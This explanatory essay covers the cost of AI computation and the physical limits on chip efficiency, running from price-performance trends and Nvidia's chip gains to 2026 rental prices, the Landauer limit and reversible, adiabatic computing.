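# How far AI chips are from physical limits, and whether AI computation can keep getting cheaper

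## What sets the price of AI computation

The AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants run on models, each a set of many billions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its data well, and every answer to a user then takes further arithmetic on them. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* gives figures of about 10^26 FLOP for training a leading model and about 10^14 for answering one chatbot message. Most of this arithmetic happens on AI chips, which are processors built for the purpose. The price of AI computation is what the owner of these chips pays, in hardware and electricity, for each operation.

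The price of AI computation has fallen for decades, partly because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistor, the tiny switch from which digital chips are built. That shrinking is nearing its end. People who debate AI risk ask whether the price could stop falling too, perhaps for decades, because that would affect how fast AI can keep improving.

AI progress has so far relied on ever more computation. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth in computation, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

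Budgets cannot keep multiplying at that pace. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, put the cost of a frontier training system for 2026 at $22–28 billion and extended the trend to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks the 2030 figure "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets level off, the computation in a training system grows only as fast as the price of computation falls. Nesov puts that growth at about 1.4-fold a year, down from 3.55-fold. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold expansion of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. This estimate assumes that the price keeps falling; if it stayed flat, a flat budget would buy the same amount of computation every year.

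It is less clear how much that would slow AI itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software task that an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the model, this length depends on training computation and on the quality of the algorithms, which improve through experiments that also use computation. If computation grows half as fast, task length therefore grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper forecasts that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend up to 2025 had suggested. This forecast assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate, so the delay would be longer if prices stopped falling.

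The model's weak point is its assumption that experiments, rather than researchers' labour, are scarce. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without more chips, chip prices would affect progress less, and Whitfill and colleagues state that they exclude this case. They tested one of their model's predictions on two families of language models and found a good fit, but they do not call it decisive.

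The price of computation could stop falling because physics forbids further improvement, because engineers can't build what physics allows, or because buyers keep paying the same for chips that cost less to make. Each possibility requires different evidence, and the first step in telling them apart is to look inside a chip.

### The parts of an AI chip

A transistor has a terminal called the gate, and the voltage on the gate decides whether current can flow between two other terminals. High and low voltages stand for 1 and 0. A handful of transistors wired together make a logic gate, for instance one whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and logic gates in turn make circuits that add and multiply. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, counted 368 transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers,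 that is, numbers from 0 to 15. (CMOS is the standard technology of digital chips, in which voltages on silicon transistors represent bits.)

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. It performs about 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, a format known as FP16. Its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so it completes roughly half a million operations per tick. This parallelism distinguishes an AI chip from the main processor of an ordinary computer. It is useful because most of the arithmetic in a model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and few of the individual multiplications depend on each other's results.

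A processor also needs memory to hold the numbers it works on. Its built-in memory, called SRAM and made from transistors, is fast but far too small to hold a large model. The model sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and its numbers travel from there to the arithmetic circuits and back. In a step called packaging, a manufacturer connects the processor and memory by mounting them on a common base full of very fine wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC also makes the processors, while three other firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the memory.

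Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has 192 gigabytes of HBM and two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the production cost to memory, $1,100 to packaging, and less than 15 percent to the processor dies. The dies, which do the arithmetic, therefore cost less than either the memory or the packaging. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the major designers' component spending on AI chips by late 2025.

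The same B200 analysis implies that Nvidia keeps about 80 percent of the selling price as gross margin, which puts that price near $32,000. The margin is what remains after production costs such as silicon and memory. Part of it pays for research and software, and part is profit that Nvidia can earn while demand exceeds supply. Prices can also change when the technology doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

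### Moore's law and price-performance

Discussions of computing costs usually start from Moore's law, and usually from a version that its author did not write. Gordon Moore was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), and the article is about cost. Moore observed that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to contain a fault, so the yield, the fraction of chips that work, goes down. If a packaged chip costs C to make, holds N components and works with probability Y, then

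cost per working component = C / (N × Y)

In a made-up example, a $10 chip with 10 components and a 90 percent yield costs $1.11 per component. With 50 components and a 60 percent yield, it costs 33 cents per component, and with 200 components and a 10 percent yield, 50 cents. The cost per component is lowest at some number of components between these extremes. Moore wrote in 1965 that this number was 50 and was doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

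Moore had little evidence for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. A decade later he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the figure most people now quote.

Moore's law originally concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Popular versions drop the condition about cost and count only how many transistors fit on a chip. But transistor density can rise without making transistors cheaper. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites industry estimates in which this happened after 2011.

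Buyers of AI chips care about price-performance, the computing speed they get per dollar of hardware (FLOP/s per dollar), rather than the number of transistors. Engineers can raise price-performance without adding transistors, by arranging them so that more do useful arithmetic or by storing each number in fewer bits so that each operation needs a smaller circuit. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Denser transistors were only one cause of that improvement. So the end of Moore's law, in either version, does not by itself determine what happens to price-performance.

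### The cost of one operation

Price-performance covers the purchase of a chip but not its running. A simple formula includes both:

dollars per FLOP = chip price / (FLOP/s × lifetime in seconds × share of time in use) + electricity price per joule / (FLOP/J)

The first term is the price of the chip divided by the number of operations it will perform before its owner retires it. The second is the cost of the electricity for one operation. FLOP/J is energy efficiency, the number of operations per joule, and a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second.

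Ho and colleagues' figures for an H100 in 2023 are out of date but make a clear example. The chip sold for $30,000, drew 700 watts and had a useful life of about five years, and American industrial customers paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Five years is 158 million seconds, so a chip running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 1.6 × 10^23 operations, which makes the hardware term 1.9 × 10^-19 dollars per FLOP. For the electricity term, 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is 2.8 × 10^-8 dollars per joule, and the H100 performed about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which gives 2 × 10^-20 dollars per FLOP. With both terms included, one dollar bought about 5 × 10^18 operations. Over the five years, electricity cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip.

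No chip runs at its peak speed all the time. Nesov assumes that training runs achieve 40 percent of it, partly because processors wait for data. At that rate the hardware term is two and a half times as large as at peak speed. If the chip draws nearly full power while it waits, the electricity term grows by nearly the same factor, and the ratio between the two hardly changes.

If the H100 had used no electricity at all, the cost of an operation would have fallen by about 9 percent. If efficiency had instead stayed at its 2023 level while hardware kept getting cheaper, the cost could have fallen elevenfold before only the cost of electricity remained. A limit on energy efficiency therefore sets a floor under the price of computation, but does not by itself keep the price at today's level. Ho and colleagues argue that this floor holds for as long as electricity stays expensive, however cheap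 chips become to make.

How close AI computation is to its price floor depends on whether the chip is counted at its selling price or its manufacturing cost. An AI chip at full load now draws around 1,000 watts, so five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $4,400. That is about 14% of the $32,000 selling price of a B200, but more than two thirds of the $6,400 it costs to make one. Hardware makes up most of the buyer's bill partly because most of the chip's price is the seller's margin. If competition removed most of that margin, buyers would see a large one-time drop in price, and the chips' energy efficiency would then matter much more than it does now.

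### Costs outside the formula

A chip needs a building, a power supply, cooling, and the switches and cables that connect it to thousands of others. Neither Epoch AI's chip costs nor the formula includes these. Nesov puts the full cost of a system of 100,000 H100s at about $45,000 per chip, 1.5 times the cost of the chip alone.

Epoch AI's 2026 model of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment provides a fuller account. The data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership, which is about $8.5 billion a year. The model's inputs for electricity (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 percent utilisation, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads) imply an annual bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7 percent of that total. Hardware is therefore still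 the main cost three years after the H100 example. One reason is that computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar of chips still needs roughly the same number of watts.

Some of the missing costs do depend on energy. A less efficient chip needs more cooling and a bigger power connection for the same work, so the 7 percent understates what better efficiency would save. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips themselves. But even doubling the H100's electricity bill to allow for this brings it to only a fifth of the chip's price.

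The formula also leaves out interest. It spreads the purchase price evenly over the chip's life, whereas Epoch AI counts 24 percent of a server's price as a cost each year, to cover wear and the return investors expect. For a $30,000 chip, that comes to $7,200 a year, compared with $6,000 under the formula with a five-year life.

The assumed hardware lifetime can matter more than either correction. In the same model, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Owners retire chips partly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. If new chips stopped improving, owners would keep their hardware until it wore out, and the cost per operation would continue to fall for a while without technical progress. This gain would come only once, so it could not sustain decades of decline.

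### Where physics enters

Three physical limits could keep the terms of the formula from improving. Conventional chips release heat whenever they erase a bit or charge a wire, which limits how many operations they can perform per joule. Heat alone would switch transistors below a certain size on and off at random, which limits how much computing speed manufacturers can gain by packing more of them onto a piece of silicon. Memory can deliver numbers to the processor only at a limited rate, and when it falls behind, arithmetic circuits that the buyer has paid for sit idle.

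## How fast AI computation has become cheaper, and why

A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing performance as a dollar spent at the start of 2023. Epoch AI calculated this from sales of 24 chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, its researchers added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided the total by what those chips cost:

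performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars, so general inflation does not distort the result.

Epoch AI measures bit-operations per second per dollar rather than FLOP/s per dollar. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so the chip's score stays the same if halving the precision only doubles the speed. An H100 performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and the product is 1.6 × 10^16 in both cases. At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 scores about 6 × 10^11 per dollar. The average across all chips sold rose from 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025.

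Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and got growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth from the first quarter to the last averaged only about 40 percent a year. The fitted rate is higher because the series was nearly flat at first and then climbed steeply, so the fitted line starts well below the actual value for early 2023.

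This pattern follows the arrival of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply the following averages:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

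Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Most of the improvement came from buyers switching to newer chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose only 25 percent over the whole period, through a lower price and inflation. By late 2025 most buyers had switched, and average performance per dollar rose less than 3 percent in the final quarter. Growth was also slow in 2023 and early 2024 before it sped up, so a flat year or two is weak evidence of a lasting halt.

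Value for money also varied widely among chips on sale at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored eighteen times as much per dollar as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but counts Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would have paid.

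### The longer trend

The usual estimate for a longer period is slower growth. Epoch AI also reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 32 percent a year. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) takes the same figure from *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. In a ten-year forecast, growth of 32 percent a year multiplies performance per dollar by 16, compared with 54 for growth of 49 percent a year.

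One reason for the gap is that the longer trend compares successive generations of chips, whereas the new series tracks what buyers bought. The new series covers less than three years, and in that time most spending moved from one generation to the next. Over such a short period, a shift like this can easily make the measured rate higher or lower than the long-run rate.

But the short window can't be the whole explanation. In the same unit and in constant dollars, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which is again a gain of about 49 percent a year. The comparison covers only two chips, both top models from one company, so it can't establish a trend for the whole market. But it suggests that the choice of chips and units matters as well as the choice of years. Nesov's assumption of 1.4-fold growth a year after budgets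 level off lies between the two estimates.

### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of the company's own progress. In a 2023 keynote, Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning*, he compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100 and found that the speed of a single chip at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in ten years. Journalists had already named this pace Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, as NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law* recounts. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 and a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years. The factors multiply:

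| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the B200 gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | none | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

The manufacturing process, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed a factor of three in twelve years, or about 10 percent a year, while chip speed doubled every year. Over those years Nvidia moved from a process called 28 nanometres to one called 4 nanometres, which sounds like a sevenfold improvement. Dally called these numbers "a little bit made up" in a talk published in 2026 as part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. The spacing of the metal wires on the chip, which he considers the measure that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of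 three.

Smaller number formats contributed the most. The K20X did its AI arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, while the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, which need much smaller multiplying circuits.

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a processor can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers involved. Dally estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), based on an older manufacturing process for comparison. One multiplication and one addition take only 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth as much. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 tables of numbers at once, with 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but the arithmetic for each instruction takes 110. In current chips the overhead is down to about 11 percent, so eliminating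 it would save little more energy.

The last two factors are less impressive than they look. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's version doubles the speed only when half the numbers in a table are zeros in a suitable pattern. The final doubling came from counting the B200's two dies as one chip, and Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" by doing so. Buyers pay for both dies, so this doubling did little by itself to make computation cheaper.

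The whole breakdown warrants some caution. It comes from the company that designed the chips, and it describes speed per chip, while chip prices rose steeply over the same years. The starting point also inflates the gain, because Nvidia built the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, and the first changes to suit AI were bound to bring large improvements. Dally also judged the manufacturing process by performance per watt. A breakdown based on silicon area could attribute more than a factor of three to the process, because denser transistors also let designers fit more arithmetic circuits onto a die.

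The total gain is much smaller when measured in Epoch AI's unit, bit-operations per second. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers divides the total by eight, which leaves a gain of about 630-fold. Number formats still contribute a factor of four to that gain, because they sped chips up 32-fold while the numbers became only eight times shorter.

The gains that made up for slow progress in manufacturing will be hard to repeat. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers is a one-time gain, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. In his 2024 slides, Dally still expected about another tenfold improvement in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, far less than the 1,250-fold improvement in energy efficiency he reported for the previous twelve years.

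### When peak speed misleads

All the figures so far use peak speed, the number on a chip's specification sheet. The share of that speed a chip reaches in practice depends on the task, and it is especially low when a chatbot writes an answer.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the two stages of this work for Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In the first stage, the chips process all of the user's text in parallel, and their arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, they write the answer one token at a time, reading the model's 500 gigabytes from memory again for each token. Each read takes about 0.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.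 Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but in Epoch AI's example, reading from memory still limits the speed of the second stage.

A rack of Nvidia's GB300s has 50 percent more peak speed at 4-bit precision than a rack of GB200s, but the same memory bandwidth. In the price-performance series, the GB300 scores about a third higher per dollar. When reading from memory is the bottleneck, the extra arithmetic speed goes unused, although the GB300's larger memory lets it serve more users at a time. Epoch AI also compared its model with 111 test runs of a closely related version of Kimi. In the best fit, chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also reflects delays in communication between chips.

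Peak speed can also understate progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. (Inference means running a model after it has been trained.) *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combines this index with chip sales. It reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, which cancels out when one is divided by the other. For each unit of peak arithmetic speed, the world's chips could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before.

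According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, agents make such different demands on hardware because much of each new request repeats earlier text. The system saves time by keeping its earlier intermediate results, but these fill up memory and often have to move between chips. Improvements to memory and connections therefore help agents more than their effect on peak speed would suggest. The size of this effect is uncertain. Six months earlier, Epoch AI had projected that inference capacity for a fixed model would grow at nearly the same rate as arithmetic capacity, for both short and long requests.

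Chip makers' own comparisons can give much larger numbers. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, in Nvidia's measurements on recorded sessions of coding agents, a token costs 35 times less on its Vera Rubin system than on a GB300 system. But Nvidia chose the workload, and the older system does badly on it, so the price of arithmetic in general may have fallen far less.

### Prices in late 2026

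Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025. It gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for its whole time on sale, so it would not show if a shortage made one of the other chips more expensive. Most of these chips have no official list price. Epoch AI's comparison with the P100 implies that a GB300 cost roughly $40,000 in 2025.

Rental prices are easier to follow, and they rose in 2026. In June, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (中财网, 2026) cited a research note showing that the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. Cloud companies had no capacity left to rent without a contract, and buyers of a thousand chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28 an hour for an H100 in early September, 22 percent more than a month earlier, and attributes the increase to companies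 that could not get enough newer chips and turned to the H100 instead. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

The level of prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November. These are "implied" prices, so comparing them with Ornn's September figure of $6.75 for a B200 would exaggerate or hide a real change.

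Even the lower H100 rental price, $2.74 an hour, is high for a chip that came out in 2022. At that price, an H100 rented around the clock brings in $24,000 a year, nearly as much as it cost to buy in 2025. The owner also has to pay for the server, building and electricity, but the chip has kept much of its value.

The shortage also meant that companies buying chips gained more from better technology than those renting them. By Nvidia's peak figures, a B200 performs 2.5 times as many bit-operations per second as an H100. On Ornn in September it cost 2.1 times as much to rent, so switching to the newer chip gave a renter only about 20 percent more performance per dollar. A company that bought its chips in late 2025 got about 75 percent more performance per dollar by choosing a GB200 over an H100.

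Prices rose even though production was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second quarter, and that their total computing power was twice as high. Demand appears to have grown even faster. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, and predicted a shortage that would raise the price of the best models. It called its estimates highly uncertain, partly because the size of the models can't be inferred from token counts. Rents have risen since then, which fits the prediction.

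## The minimum energy of a calculation, and reversible computing

The shortage of 2026 made AI computation more expensive even though the chips had not changed. Physics sets a more lasting limit on its cost, because a computer must give off heat when it erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this argument in 1961. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit.

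Suppose a memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer forces the memory to 0, whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale: for W equally likely states it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the memory's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they do so by absorbing heat:

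heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule covers at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Experiments agree with the theory. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made of a single microscopic particle in a trap with two valleys. When they erased the bit slowly, the average heat released settled at kT ln 2. Faster erasure released more. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the test to tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory.

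The limit is proportional to temperature, but cooling a computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because refrigeration uses up the savings. At 4 kelvin the limit is 75 times lower than at 300. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300, so each joule used by the computer takes 75 in total, which cancels the gain exactly. Real refrigerators need several times more work. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at about 4 kelvin and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. Refrigeration removes much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

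### How many bits one operation erases

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, used the Landauer limit to estimate how much more efficient AI chips could become. The research organisation Forethought published their note, which they label as rough. It considers operations on 8-bit numbers. An addition or multiplication takes in two such numbers and returns one, so about 8 bits disappear. The authors add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10 erasures per FLOP:

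3 × 10^20 erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J

They estimate that current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement. Nvidia's B200 performs about 5 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule at peak speed, about half their figure, but a factor of two matters little in a gap this large.

The figure of 10 erasures matters much more. It is based only on the operation's inputs and outputs, but an ordinary circuit loses information at every logic gate in between. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the circuit keeps no record of which. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* calculates an average entropy loss of 0.824k per use for equally likely inputs, or about 1.2 bits.

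The 4-bit multiplier of 368 transistors that Ho and colleagues counted contains perhaps 75 gates. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many, so it would erase roughly 300 bits per multiplication. A still more pessimistic count comes from Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, who consider what would happen if every transistor in a processor discarded a bit for each computation. An H100 has about 70,000 transistors for every 8-bit operation it completes per tick of its clock. The ceiling depends heavily on which count is right:

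| What the chip discards | Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom above 10^13 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference between inputs and result | 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000× |
| One bit at every gate of a multiplier | about 300 | 10^18 | 100,000× |
| One bit at every transistor on each tick | about 70,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 500× |

The last row is too pessimistic, since most transistors on a chip do not switch in any given clock cycle. The middle row is a fair guess for today's arithmetic circuits, and it lowers Forethought's estimate by one and a half orders of magnitude.

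The number of erasures can also be much lower than 10, because the limit depends on how much information a step loses on average. DeBenedictis and colleagues analyse a memory cell that learns from a stream of data. In their example, the cell receives something to learn in only 1 percent of steps, and 99 percent of the time it already holds the right value. It loses an average of 0.0006k per step, over a thousand times less than the AND gate. Forethought's figure is therefore an estimate for one type of machine, and the figure for a different design could be higher or lower.

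### Why reliable switching takes more energy

A chip that used only kT ln 2 of energy on each bit would be useless because it could not hold bits reliably. To hold a bit, a device needs an energy barrier between its 0 and 1 states, and random thermal motion sometimes carries the device over that barrier. For a barrier of height E, the chance of this at any moment is about e^(-E/kT), which is one half when E = kT ln 2.

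Thermal noise could cause an error in any of an H100's transistors at any clock tick, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 possible errors per second. If each transistor has one independent chance of error per tick, limiting errors to one a year requires an energy barrier of about 64 kT, or about 90 times the Landauer limit.

Speed raises the minimum energy further, because a fast transistor must carry a large current when it is on and leak very little when it is off. According to *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023), the ratio between these currents can't exceed e^(E/kT), where E is now the switching energy per electron in the transistor's channel. A ratio of one million therefore takes at least 14 kT per electron. With ten electrons in the channel, the minimum is 140 kT, or 200 times the Landauer limit.

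If erasing each bit takes 100 times the minimum energy, Forethought's 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J falls to 3 × 10^17. If each operation also requires 300 erasures, it falls to 10^16, about a thousand times the efficiency of current chips. The ceiling for ordinary CMOS is lower. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, citing Epoch AI, allow for only about a 200-fold gain within the current paradigm.

These calculations assume that the chip discards the energy of each signal after using it. Thermal noise sets the minimum energy of a signal, but as Frank and Edwards point out, no law of physics requires the chip to turn that energy into heat.

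### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. A step is logically reversible if its outputs determine its inputs, and such a step has no minimum energy requirement. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate sets it back to 0. Reversible gates like this one can carry out any computation, given some extra bits.

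A computer that never erases anything soon fills its memory with old intermediate results. Landauer therefore considered the idea a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the intermediate results by undoing each step instead of erasing them. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed how to reduce the extra time by using somewhat more memory.

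Supplying blank memory also takes energy, because a computer that runs for years has to erase old answers to make room for new ones. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, warn that reversible computing can seem to need no energy if the preparation of fresh memory isn't counted.

AI might need to erase very little information per operation, because models reuse each number many times. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations on only two million inputs. If the computer did the multiplication reversibly and erased only the 8-bit inputs at the end, it would erase less than 0.01 bits per operation. Demaine and colleagues found a comparable saving in an algorithm that finds the shortest routes through a network using steps much like table multiplication. Their partly reversible version reduces erasures by a factor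 proportional to the number of points in the network, while time and memory grow by at most a constant factor.

There is also direct evidence that reversible steps can dissipate less energy than the limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment in which researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

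### Charging a wire slowly

In a real chip, most of the avoidable heat comes from how the circuits move electric charge. A wire and the transistor gates attached to it act as a capacitor, a store of charge with capacitance C. To write a 1, a conventional chip connects this capacitor to a supply at voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at that voltage, which takes energy CV². The capacitor stores half of this energy, and the other half turns to heat in the circuit's resistance, however large or small that resistance is. To write a 0, the chip connects the capacitor to ground, which turns the stored ½CV² to heat as well.

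The first loss occurs because the full voltage of the supply initially falls across the resistance. If the supply instead rises gradually from zero to V over a time t, the capacitor's voltage keeps up with it and the difference stays small. The current is then about CV/t. Heat in a resistance R is the current squared times R times the duration:

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

RC is the circuit's natural response time. With t = 20RC, the loss is 0.05CV², a tenth of the loss from abrupt charging. Below t = 2RC, the formula gives no saving. Gradually lowering the supply voltage afterwards lets the charge flow back into the supply for reuse. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

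Adiabatic switching works well only with reversible logic. To recover the charge on a wire, the circuit must connect it to a supply at the same voltage, which requires information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the circuit has already lost the information that determined the bit, it must discharge the wire abruptly. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, stresses that an erasure in such a circuit therefore dissipates a full CV² rather than kT ln 2, and puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the Landauer limit. Frank and Edwards cite an industry forecast of about 2 × 10^-16 joules per signal by 2030, which would still be 70,000 times the limit. Reversible logic could therefore save a great deal of energy long before chips approach kT ln 2.

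Slowing down helps only up to a point. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and a slower operation gives them more time to do it. With leakage power P, the loss per operation is roughly

(RC/t) × CV² + P × t

plus a fixed loss from imperfect switching. The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, so at the best speed half of it is leakage. The power supply has its own losses as well. It has to produce the gradual rise and fall and take the charge back, usually with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Many adiabatic designs also represent each bit on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

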